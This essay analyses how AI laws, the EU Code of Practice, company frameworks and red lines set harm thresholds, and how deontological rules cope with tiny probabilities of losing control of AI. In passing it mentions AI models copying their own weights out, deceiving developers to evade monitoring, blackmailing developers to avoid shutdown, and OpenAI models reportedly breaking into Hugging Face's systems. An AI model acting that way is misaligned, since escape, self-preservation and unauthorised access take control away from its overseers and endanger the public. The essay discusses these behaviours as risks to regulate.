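When each category has its own limit, it matters who decides what belongs in each one. In 2024 SpaceX asked the FAA to waive the launch limit for some Starship test flights. The flights nearly reached orbit, but officials classed them as suborbital, so a single limit of 1 in 10,000 covered both launch and reentry. Under the 2016 rules, an orbital mission has a separate limit of that size for each phase. The classification therefore halved the total risk SpaceX could impose, though a slightly higher flight that counted as orbital might have been no safer.

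In this case the border between categories worked against the company, but an AI developer that drew its own borders could use them to its advantage. It might divide deaths from cyberattacks into deaths from attacks on hospitals, power grids and water supplies, and give each the limit that used to cover all three. Or it might record an attack on a hospital as economic damage, where there is more room under the limit. To keep splitting from raising the total allowed, the new limits must add up to the old one, which is the launch rules' arithmetic in reverse. This works only for harms measured in the same unit. For harms with no common unit, the best protection is probably for someone other than the company to fix the categories in advance. The experts in the survey strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and preferred panels that include governments, academics and the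 people affected (1.08).

Companies can also choose what to compare a model with. Where a danger such as cybercrime already exists without the model, Koessler and colleagues think limits should usually cover the risk the model adds. But if each release is allowed to add a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster on top of the risk from earlier models, ten releases can add 1 in 10,000 without anyone breaking a limit. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, especially for models that anyone can download, since a developer can't withdraw them. They don't want the existing level of danger to become the standard for what is acceptable.

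### When every plan breaks a limit

With limits of 5 deaths and 1 in 50,000, plans A and B both fail. If the company can keep its model back, the rule is clear, and it should adopt neither plan. But suppose the plans would replace an older system that hospitals depend on and that causes 30 deaths a year. Keeping that system would break the limit on deaths by more than plan A does. Every option then breaks a limit, and the limits don't determine which option is least bad.

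The company could choose the plan that exceeds its limit by the smallest factor. Plan A causes twice the permitted number of deaths, and plan B has five times the permitted chance of losing control, so the company would choose plan A. However, this treats 5 deaths a year as equivalent to a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing control, which is still an exchange rate. Alternatively, regulators could decide in advance which limit to relax first. That would rank the harms strictly, but only in emergencies.

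The FAA leaves such decisions to officials. Its *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016) concerns a SpaceX request to exceed the old debris limit of 30 in a million. The waiver took effect in December 2015, seven months before the FAA replaced that limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. A company that exceeds a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could then block the release or demand more tests. Officials would still need some basis for choosing between more deaths and a higher chance of losing control, but they would have to choose openly and case by case, and other people could challenge their decisions. This would only work if officials were willing to refuse requests.

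## What AI laws, company frameworks and red lines do now

Few of today's AI rules would make an official choose between plans A and B. Most cover a short list of disasters, such as loss of control, and leave ordinary accidental deaths to other laws. A company that could save six lives a year by accepting a tenfold higher chance of losing control of its AI would find rules about the added risk but almost nothing about the lives saved.

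### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, comes closest to a system of separate limits. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed. The Code does not bind companies or courts, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes it and the Commission's guidelines as the most authoritative interpretations of the AI Act short of a court ruling.

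The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers the worst dangers. It applies only to the most advanced models and was written with 5 to 15 companies in mind. Those companies must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control, which the Code defines broadly; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

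For each risk, the company has to define measurable tiers of model ability, including at least one the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, it might set one tier at finding known flaws in software and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended power company without help. The AI company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin in case tests are weak or users get around safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must not go ahead. It has to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

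Under the Code, one unacceptable risk is enough to stop a release. But each company defines its own risk tiers and judges whether it has stayed within them. It also has to judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, and the Code has no method for combining a risk of manipulation with a risk of cyberattack. A company may express its estimates as a word such as "moderate", as a grid of likelihood and impact, or as a range of percentages multiplied by a range of damage in euros. Signatories can therefore use a single metric, but they don't have to.

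### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American states have put numbers in their definitions. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

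The definition gives a number for severity but describes the probability only as "material", so it is unclear from the text whether plan B's 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing control qualifies. Plan A's ten deaths a year fall outside the definition unless they happen in one incident. Ten thousand deaths a year from bad medical advice given to one patient at a time would also fall outside it.

The definition doesn't work as a limit either, because the law doesn't forbid anyone to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A developer of the largest models with revenue above $500 million has to publish a framework that explains how it sets its own thresholds and what it does when a model reaches them. The state can fine it for not publishing, misleading the public, failing to report serious incidents, or breaking its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about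 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends this emphasis on transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter than the final law. It would have barred companies, according to the business news site PYMNTS, from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion of damage. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or swap its whole text for California's, and the compromise replaced much of the original.

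The final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition and does not ban risky releases. Companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines for repeat violations go up to $3 million. Governor Hochul signed the act on 27 March 2026, but according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. In November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law that has a "virtually identical" definition and takes effect on the same day.

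### The bill Anthropic circulated

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's story about a confidential bill, obtained in October 2026, that Anthropic had been pitching to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing. Companies could pay the evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

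Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that officials would have to show that nothing short of a "blocking order" could prevent the catastrophe. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the thresholds came straight from California law. He said the bill wouldn't free companies from liability or remove the government's other tools, and he accepted that it might be time to revisit the thresholds.

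Cimino is right about where the numbers came from, but in California they determine what a company must plan for and tell the public about, while in the draft they would determine when the government may step in. The word "imminent" also affects which risks qualify. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a model escapes and kills everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, but a lawyer would struggle to call it imminent. A model about to help someone kill 60 people would clearly qualify.

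Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected that the bill would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life. That seems a little unfair, because any rule about when officials may block a product needs some minimum harm, and a vague minimum isn't obviously kinder than a number. The objection to imminence is harder to answer, because if a loss of control might be permanent, people would have to act well before it was imminent. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim says he thinks the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He much prefers the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill by two members of the House. Anthropic has since said it will revise its draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after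 a safety backlash* (2026).

### What companies promise

The companies' frameworks look more like the EU's Code than the American laws. By June 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published one. The forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the frameworks worked at that time.

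The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, such as PhD-level skill in biology. When a model crosses one, the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue training it. OpenAI's test was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic's staff had to write an assessment showing that the company's safeguards did enough. Neither test uses a numerical limit. The forum explains that estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative, and that the numbers companies do have often come from asking experts rather than from past accidents.

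The frameworks also let companies withhold or weaken protections depending on what competitors did. Google wrote that its decision to adopt its protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI said so publicly, confirmed that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still protected people better than the competitor did. Anthropic had a similar clause and promised to push for regulation if it used the clause.

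These exits make sense for someone who wants to minimize total risk, since a careful company that falls behind may leave the field to careless ones. But a company that moves a red line when a competitor crosses it isn't treating that line as a side constraint. Its reasoning is closer to that of the company that sells a government limited surveillance software because a rival would sell something worse.

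### Joining deaths and dollars with "or"

Here are the main rules side by side, with the company frameworks as they stood in June 2025:

| Rule | Who set it | Harms covered | Unit | What a breach triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Experts appointed by the Commission; voluntary | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and others the company identifies | Tiers of model ability, which the company writes | No release until the risk is acceptable |
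| SB 53 | California | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | No ban; fines for secrecy or for breaking the company's own framework |
| RAISE Act | New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California, with higher fines for repeat violations |
| Draft federal bill | Anthropic's proposal | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, evading control | Same figures, but the risk must be imminent | The government could have the model blocked |
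| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic frameworks | Each company | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour | Levels of model ability | More safeguards, or a pause |

Four of the five laws, bills and codes covered here, counting Illinois, join deaths and dollars with "or"; the EU's Code does not. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, also used "or", describing a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Model Forum's general description refers to severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage.

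California's SB 53 treats an AI incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The "or" lets lawmakers avoid adding the two kinds of harm together. An AI-assisted cyberattack that killed 40 people, seriously injured no one else and destroyed $900 million of property would reach 80% of one limit and 90% of the other, for a total of 170%, but it would not count as catastrophic. An attack that killed 51 people would count even if it destroyed no property.

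The pairs still suggest an exchange rate, if the people who wrote them thought the two figures were about equally bad:

| Text | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of SB 53 | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, RAISE and Anthropic's draft bill | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Britain's National Risk Register ("catastrophic") | 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | £10 million or more |
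| Anthropic's 2023 framework | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |

An early version of SB 53, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, set thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion. Lawmakers later cut 100 people to 50 but kept the $1 billion, which doubled the implied price per person from $10 million to $20 million, though probably no one thought of it that way. The implied price per death is higher still, because a serious injury counts as much as a death. If all 50 victims were injured, and ten major injuries counted as one death, as on Britain's railways, the price would be $200 million per death.

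The simplest explanation is that the people choosing these figures wanted to exclude small incidents and picked round numbers. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objects that nobody has justified drawing the line at thousands of deaths rather than 100,000, or at hundreds of billions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions. A company could argue for a higher figure to put its model in a lower risk class. She wants international groups of researchers, ethicists and economists to work out reasons for the numbers and decide how to count social disruption and lasting environmental damage.

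California at least has a procedure for revising some of its definitions. Every year from 2027, a state department must recommend updates to what counts as a frontier model or a frontier developer. That requirement doesn't cover the harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

### When a model escapes and nobody is hurt

These rules treat loss of control differently, as one case shows. Suppose a model copies its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to a computer outside the company, and engineers delete the copy before it does any damage.

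The EU's Code requires a company to tell the Commission's AI Office within five days if a model smuggles out its own weights, because this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is harmed. Under California's SB 53, escaped or stolen weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if somebody is injured or killed. If nobody is, the company would have to report the escape only if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the only clause in SB 53 that covers a failure of control before anyone is harmed, and New York's lawmakers copied it.

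The difference is larger for a permanent loss of control in which people stay healthy and rich. In the three state laws and Anthropic's draft, evading control matters only as a way of causing deaths or property damage, so an AI that took over without causing either would not count as a catastrophic risk. Under the European Code, loss of control is one of the four risks, with no minimum number of deaths. Someone who values human control for its own sake should therefore prefer the Code.

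Company frameworks fall in between. Their thresholds for autonomous behaviour depend on what a model can do, so a company might have to add safeguards long before anyone dies. But the Frontier Model Forum justifies including these abilities on the grounds that they could lead to severe harm to people or the economy. If a company became convinced that its AI would rule kindly, that justification would give it no reason to keep the threshold.

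The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents are an unusual case of officials ranking unlike harms. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations or serious damage to health, property or the environment. The order presumably follows how quickly officials need to act. Officials can rank harms by urgency without deciding how bad each one is, so the shorter deadline for a blackout doesn't show that the drafters think it is worse than a death.

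### Where democracy and discrimination drop out

In the earlier example, a government uses AI to score journalists for loyalty and denies some of them press passes. The state laws don't apply because nobody dies and no property is damaged. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and they don't count the loss of a company's share value as damage.

Whether the EU's Code covers this case is open to argument. One of its four named risks is manipulation that could undermine democratic processes, but scoring journalists is surveillance rather than persuasion. The company would have to find the risk in a longer list that it only has to consider, which includes freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and concentration of power, and then decide whether the risk is "systemic". If it is, and tiers of model ability don't suit it, the company may write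 some other test. That flexibility is sensible for harms with no natural scale, but it gives companies the most freedom over the harms that are hardest to check.

The Code's narrow scope has a legal basis. The AI Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Even a small, old model can reject job applicants because of their race, so discrimination mostly fails this test, however much harm it does. Other parts of the Act cover hiring software and ban some practices outright.

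The American reasons are mostly about which companies to cover. SB 53's supporters in the California Legislature stressed that it applies only to well-resourced frontier companies, which spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that most other state AI laws and proposals are about bias, discrimination and consumer decisions, so a harm missing from New York's RAISE Act may still be covered by another law.

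The Frontier Model Forum gives the fullest defence of keeping the list of risks in company frameworks short. It says a risk belongs in a framework if the model makes it worse than existing tools do, the harm could be very large, there is a plausible path to it, and it could strike suddenly or be impossible to undo. It adds that governments everywhere recognise dangers such as biological weapons, whereas culture affects how people see many other risks. Engineers can also test for these widely recognised dangers with familiar methods.

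This is a good argument for starting with weapons, but a less convincing one for leaving out democratic erosion, which can be very large and hard to undo. Erosion fails one part of the test because it usually gives years of warning. It fails another because the forum measures size in people harmed and money lost, which hardly captures the end of a country's elections. Officials can define disasters more broadly. The US emergency agency FEMA counts extraordinary disruption to "national morale, and/or government functions" as catastrophic, and puts no number on either.

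In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks, leaving political misuse to its other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

### Red lines

A red line rules something out whatever its benefits, so the people who draw one don't need an exchange rate between harms and benefits. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on five red lines at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. It gave examples but did not settle on a list.

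Some of these are bans on doing something, and others are limits on what a system may be able to do:

| Red line | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| AI shouldn't act to increase its own power unduly | Beijing, 2024 | Ban on a behaviour |
| AI shouldn't be able to copy or improve itself without human approval | Beijing, 2024 | Limit on ability |
| AI shouldn't substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction | Beijing, 2024 | Limit on ability |
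| AI shouldn't be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself | Beijing, 2024 | Limit on ability |
| AI shouldn't be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about these dangers | Beijing, 2024 | Limit on ability |
| Nobody should let AI decide on a nuclear launch | Global Call, 2025 (example) | Ban on a use |
| Nobody should use AI for mass surveillance | Global Call, 2025 (example) | Ban on a use |

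Bans on a use are the easiest to apply, because an inspector only has to find out whether a government handed the launch decision to an AI. Limits on ability raise the same problems as company thresholds. Someone has to decide how much help is "substantial", and a test can miss one of the model's abilities. The Beijing line on cyberattacks also reintroduces a common unit. It covers serious financial losses or equivalent harm, so somebody would have to judge which harms are equivalent to those losses.

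The Beijing limits are stricter than the similar company thresholds, though neither list has legal force. A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold if it adds better safeguards, but the scientists in Beijing thought no system should have these abilities at all.

Governments will very probably miss the Global Call's deadline, since they have less than four weeks left this year to reach an enforceable agreement. On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was still asking the countries that develop AI or sit in its supply chains to agree on what it should never be permitted to do. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him asking the Human Rights Council, "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?"

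Türk also proposed a test under which an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. The test limits ability but uses behaviour as the evidence, so nobody would have to estimate a probability or a death toll before applying it. Its drawback is that people find out only after an AI has crossed the line. By the time he spoke, OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face's systems, and 15 state attorneys general had demanded that evidence be preserved.

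## Whether absolute priorities can handle small probabilities

People who draw a red line rarely know whether an act will cross it. An engineer who updates a hospital's AI system to catch more mistakes might have a tiny chance of also making it impossible to shut down. Anyone who puts avoiding loss of control first, or who treats rights as limits, needs a rule for acts that could lead to the forbidden outcome but almost certainly won't. Several philosophers think no acceptable rule exists.

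### When one in a trillion decides

Suppose a company can fund either a vaccination programme that would save 10,000 lives or a safeguard that would cut the chance of losing control of its AI by one in a trillion. If avoiding loss of control has lexical priority, the company has to choose the safeguard, even though a single metric with W set at 8 billion values it at less than a hundredth of a life.

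If preventing loss of control has absolute priority, even a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs everything else. This would happen in ordinary cases too, because a company can always spend more to make losing control very slightly less likely. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) gives an example from charity. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing Mozart's music. Paying almost anyone to paint has some chance, however small, of producing a masterpiece. So if Parfit is right, donors who want to do the most good could end up spending every donation in the world on painters, leaving nothing for people whose lives are barely worth living.

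Side constraints have the same problem. A ban on every risk of killing someone would rule out driving and making toast, though *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* puts the risk that making toast causes a fire that kills a neighbour on the order of one in billions.

One reply is that a prohibition can be comparative. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, imagines someone who must play Russian roulette on a stranger with either five or six bullets in the gun. Both are wrong, but the person should choose five. An absolute rule then tells people to pick the option least likely to break it, so at least one option is always permitted. This helps with rules like Jonas's, which forbade plans A and B alike, but not with swamping, because choosing the least likely violation is what lets a one-in-a-trillion chance of a violation outweigh 10,000 lives.

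Another option is to forbid only acts that are certain to break the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. A rule against acts that are certain to kill would let her prescribe drug B. A similar rule against losing control of AI would almost never apply, since hardly any release is certain to lead to a loss of control.

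### Ignoring chances below a cut-off

Between these extremes, a company could ignore any chance of losing control below some cut-off, such as 1 in 10,000, and forbid anything above it. This rule would allow an update with a 1 in 100,000 chance. Suppose the company makes 1,000 such updates over several years, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one leads to a loss of control is 1 − 0.99999^1,000, or about 1%, which is 100 times the cut-off. The rule would have forbidden the same changes if the company had made them all in a single release.

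Separate limits for each kind of harm allow a similar build-up when several risks are just under their limits, but here the build-up occurs within one kind. Permitting each update but forbidding all of them together also breaks a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if you may do A whether or not you do B, and may do B whether or not you do A, then you may do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases where the acts interact. If cutting either the red or the blue wire defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, you may cut the red wire only if you leave the blue one alone. The company's updates don't interact like this, so it is hard to see why each should be permitted and all of them forbidden.

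Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) made this objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with a case about two skiers. Each is heading down a different path and will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. You believe that you should kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but that you must never kill an innocent person, even one who is a threat. You don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

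Suppose that you may shoot if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5%, and that each of two skiers has a 4% chance of being innocent. You should then shoot the skier on the left, and also the skier on the right. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 7.8%, so you shouldn't shoot both. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you could kill both skiers with one bullet. It would be absurd if you were allowed to kill them with two bullets but not with one.

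### Judging each choice separately

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, accepts that a series of permitted acts can be very likely to include a wrong one, but argues that constraints apply to one choice at a time. Someone who believes in a constraint against lying won't tell a lie now, even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. If constraints don't let people trade one choice off against another, there is no reason to judge the whole series separately from the choices in it. Tarsney treats firing a single bullet at two skiers as two choices carried out with one movement.

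Criminal courts similarly apply a probability threshold to each charge separately. Harel and Porat, in *Aggregating Probabilities Across Cases*, describe a defendant who faces two unrelated charges and is 90% likely to be guilty of each. If conviction requires 95%, the court acquits on both, though the chance that the defendant committed at least one of the crimes is 99% if the two are independent. Harel and Porat ask whether courts should convict such defendants, but courts don't do so under current law.

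Tarsney admits that judging choices separately has a drawback. If the only possible shot would kill both skiers, you face one choice with a 7.8% chance of killing an innocent person, so you must let twenty people die. But if you could also have shot the skiers separately, you may fire the shot that kills both.

To show how hard it is for any absolute rule to avoid such results, Tarsney sets out a chain of cases:

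1. One person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others.
2. If so, a thousand people may each do this separately.
3. One person may then do it a thousand times over a lifetime.
4. The same person may do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. One master button may replace the thousand buttons, even if the person can no longer choose between the targets.
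6. Pressing it may be permissible even if exactly ten innocent people are certain to die, and even if their names are known.

By the end, someone may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, which the absolute rule forbade. Tarsney thinks the least bad place to stop is where the person no longer has separate buttons and has only one choice left.

This may be tolerable for a person with a rifle, who doesn't decide how many shots are possible. It is a poor rule for an AI company, which decides what counts as one release. If the company tests each update separately, a release that would fail as a whole can pass as a hundred small updates.

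Any cut-off also needs a justification for its size. Tarsney derives a cut-off from the principle that you shouldn't choose an option if another has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of quality, and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house on the day of a big game. Keeping a promise is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst. If you made no promise, watching the game is better than painting. Once the chance that you promised is at least 50%, the principle rules out going to the game, so you should paint. Below 50%, you may go to the game. This cut-off isn't arbitrary, but Tarsney grants that it looks far too lax for serious wrongs, since under it a judge could punish a defendant who had a 49% chance of being innocent. He offers it as a minimum that other principles could make stricter. For losing control of AI,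 it would need to be thousands of times stricter, and his argument provides no way to work out the exact figure.

### Judging each person's risk separately

In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the cut-off by asking what each individual can object to. The skier on the left can object to his own 4% chance of wrongly dying, but not to the risk that the skier on the right faces. Neither complaint is strong enough to rule out shooting, so you may shoot both. This also explains why a country may hold millions of trials and punish some innocent people, as long as each defendant's chance of wrongful punishment is low enough.

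Huemer replies with a case about a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways, saving many more lives than he takes. Suppose nobody may face more than a 10% chance of wrongful death.

| Tactic | Innocent people at risk | Highest risk to any one person | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother | 1, who is 10.1% likely to be innocent | 10.1% | No |
| Bomb a building | 500, who are 10% likely to be innocent | 10% | Yes |
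| Destroy one of ten cities at random | 10 million, of whom 1 million certainly die | 10% | Yes |

The rule forbids the least destructive tactic but allows the soldier to kill a million innocent people if a computer picks them at random. So each person's risk may be part of the objection, but it can't be all of it.

Lee-Stronach points out that the accumulation problem also returns whenever the risks fall on one person. For example, a patient might have three life-threatening conditions, each needing a drug that has a 4% chance of harming her. Each drug's risk is below a 5% cut-off, but the course of treatment has an 11.5% chance of harming her at least once.

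Loss of control of AI is like the patient's case, not the skiers'. One event could kill or disempower everybody, so the company's 1,000 updates together put about a 1% risk on each of the same 8 billion people, and every one of them can object to the total. Judging risks person by person is more useful for police software that might identify the wrong suspect, since each search mostly endangers someone different. For a shared catastrophe, judging risks this way leads to a limit on the total risk from all the company's decisions.

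### Discounting within a ranked order

Lee-Stronach tries to keep the ranking while ignoring remote possibilities. In his example, an official decides whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Preventing pedestrian deaths comes first, and passengers' enjoyment only breaks ties. Raising the limit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing pedestrian harm scored at 1,000, so the expected harm is 1. Keeping the limit has a 45% chance of causing harm scored at 2, so the expected harm is 0.9. Under the strict ranking, the official should keep the limit, however much passengers would enjoy the extra speed. If the official ignores any possibility with a probability below 1%, the 1 in 1,000 chance no longer counts, and the official should raise the limit.

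The justification is practical. People who worry about every remote possibility decide slowly and badly, so a policy of ignoring some of those possibilities can protect pedestrians better in the long run. Lee-Stronach therefore thinks the cut-off should depend on the stakes, the quality of the evidence and the time available.

That flexibility is essential for AI. With a cut-off of 1 in 100, the company would ignore the chance of losing control under both plan A (1 in 100,000) and plan B (1 in 10,000). It would then pick plan B for causing fewer deaths, even though the ranking was supposed to put loss of control first. A lower cut-off avoids this by letting smaller chances decide, but someone has to judge how low it should be for a harm this bad.

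Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also objects that ignoring small probabilities makes choices depend on how people describe the possibilities. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 10,000 and a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of escaping control. An analyst who lists ten equally likely ways for it to escape can put each at 1 in 20,000 and ignore them all. Lee-Stronach accepts that a moral theory has to settle how to describe a decision before his method can work.

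A different defence drops the cut-off. In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue that a believer in absolute priorities can use ordinary expected value. Lee-Stronach's thesis develops a version in which the total value of lesser goods is capped. For example, if saving a life is worth 10 points, curing headaches can add up to almost 10 points but never reach 10, so no number of cured headaches is worth a life. But a charity with a 1% chance of saving one life scores 0.1, so a charity that cures enough headaches to score 5 is the better choice.

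The same method can be applied to loss of control. Suppose, with an invented formula, that saving n lives is worth

n ÷ (n + 100,000)

of preventing one loss-of-control event for certain. Saving 10,000 lives is then worth about 0.09 of an event, which is far more than one in a trillion, so the company pays for the vaccination programme. Yet no number of lives adds up to a whole event. This is probably the best answer to swamping, because it keeps the priority where the outcomes are certain and lets people make sensible trades where they aren't.

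The formula also brings back the exchange rate. For small numbers of deaths, it treats one event as about 100,000 deaths, so the 100,000 serves as W. Plan A is better if that figure is above about 66,650, and plan B is better if it is below. This break-even point is close to the 66,667 of the simple weighted sum. Someone who adopted an absolute priority because no figure for W could be right still has to choose one.

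The cap also depends on how the company groups its decisions. A single decision that saves a million lives is worth about 0.91 of an event. A thousand decisions that save 1,000 lives each, counted separately, are worth about 9.9 events, so the priority no longer holds. Lee-Stronach finds the same problem with donations, where paying by instalments would be worth more than paying all at once. Counting all decisions together would be no better, since the value of curing a headache today would then depend on how many headaches people had cured throughout history. He suggests counting choices together when they compete for the same resources, as the parts of a company's safety budget do. This is reasonable, but the company would have to keep a running tally of lives saved.

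### A budget for the whole series

A company could instead limit the total chance of losing control across all its decisions. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year and the company made 1,000 updates that year, each update could add a risk of 1 in 10 million on average. Splitting a release into smaller parts would not help the company get around the limit, because the risk from every part would count toward the same total.

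Huemer tests the idea of a limit on total risk by applying it to criminal trials. Suppose society may not exceed some total chance of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the chance of a mistake is a thousandth of that limit. After millions of trials the total would still be far over the limit, so the country would have to stop punishing criminals or demand almost perfect proof. Giving each juror a personal risk budget is no better, because a juror who once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in the next trial, while a new juror would need only 95%. Tarsney also finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, simply because the other has used up more of a "moral risk budget".

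These objections are strong where each violation is a separate wrong to a separate person, since a bigger country will hold more trials and make more mistakes. They are much weaker for a catastrophe that could happen only once and to everyone, because people have most reason to care about the total chance that it happens. It is also not strange for a company to run out of its quota while a competitor still has some left. But somebody has to divide the budget. If every company gets its own, the total grows with each new company, and if they all share one, a careless company can use it up.

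The budget can also run out. Suppose the company has used up its 1 in 10,000 by November, and an update would save 10,000 lives at an added risk of one in a trillion. If the company enforces the budget, those lives are lost, which is the swamping problem again. If it allows the update, it accepts that enough lives can justify a little more risk, so avoiding loss of control no longer has strict priority. A budget makes this conflict rarer, which is a substantial benefit, but can't remove it. It also requires someone to estimate risks of 1 in 10 million per update, and nobody can do that for AI.

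### When the metric has no upper limit

Huemer thinks the simplest solution is to give up absolute weights. If an act is certain to break a rule, that counts against it with weight W. If the probability is p, it counts with weight p × W, and W can be large enough that only extreme circumstances outweigh it. Tarsney objects that this loses most of what was distinctive about constraints. The single metric also uses this formula, which has its own problems with small probabilities.

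With W at 8 billion, the one-in-a-trillion safeguard was worth almost nothing. But suppose a billion people at a time could live on Earth for the next billion years, each for a century. That makes 10 quadrillion people. Someone who counts all of them as lost in a catastrophe values the safeguard at 10,000 lives, the same as the vaccination programme, and would value it more if the future were longer or more crowded. So maxipok, though only a rule of thumb, can give the same advice as a strict priority.

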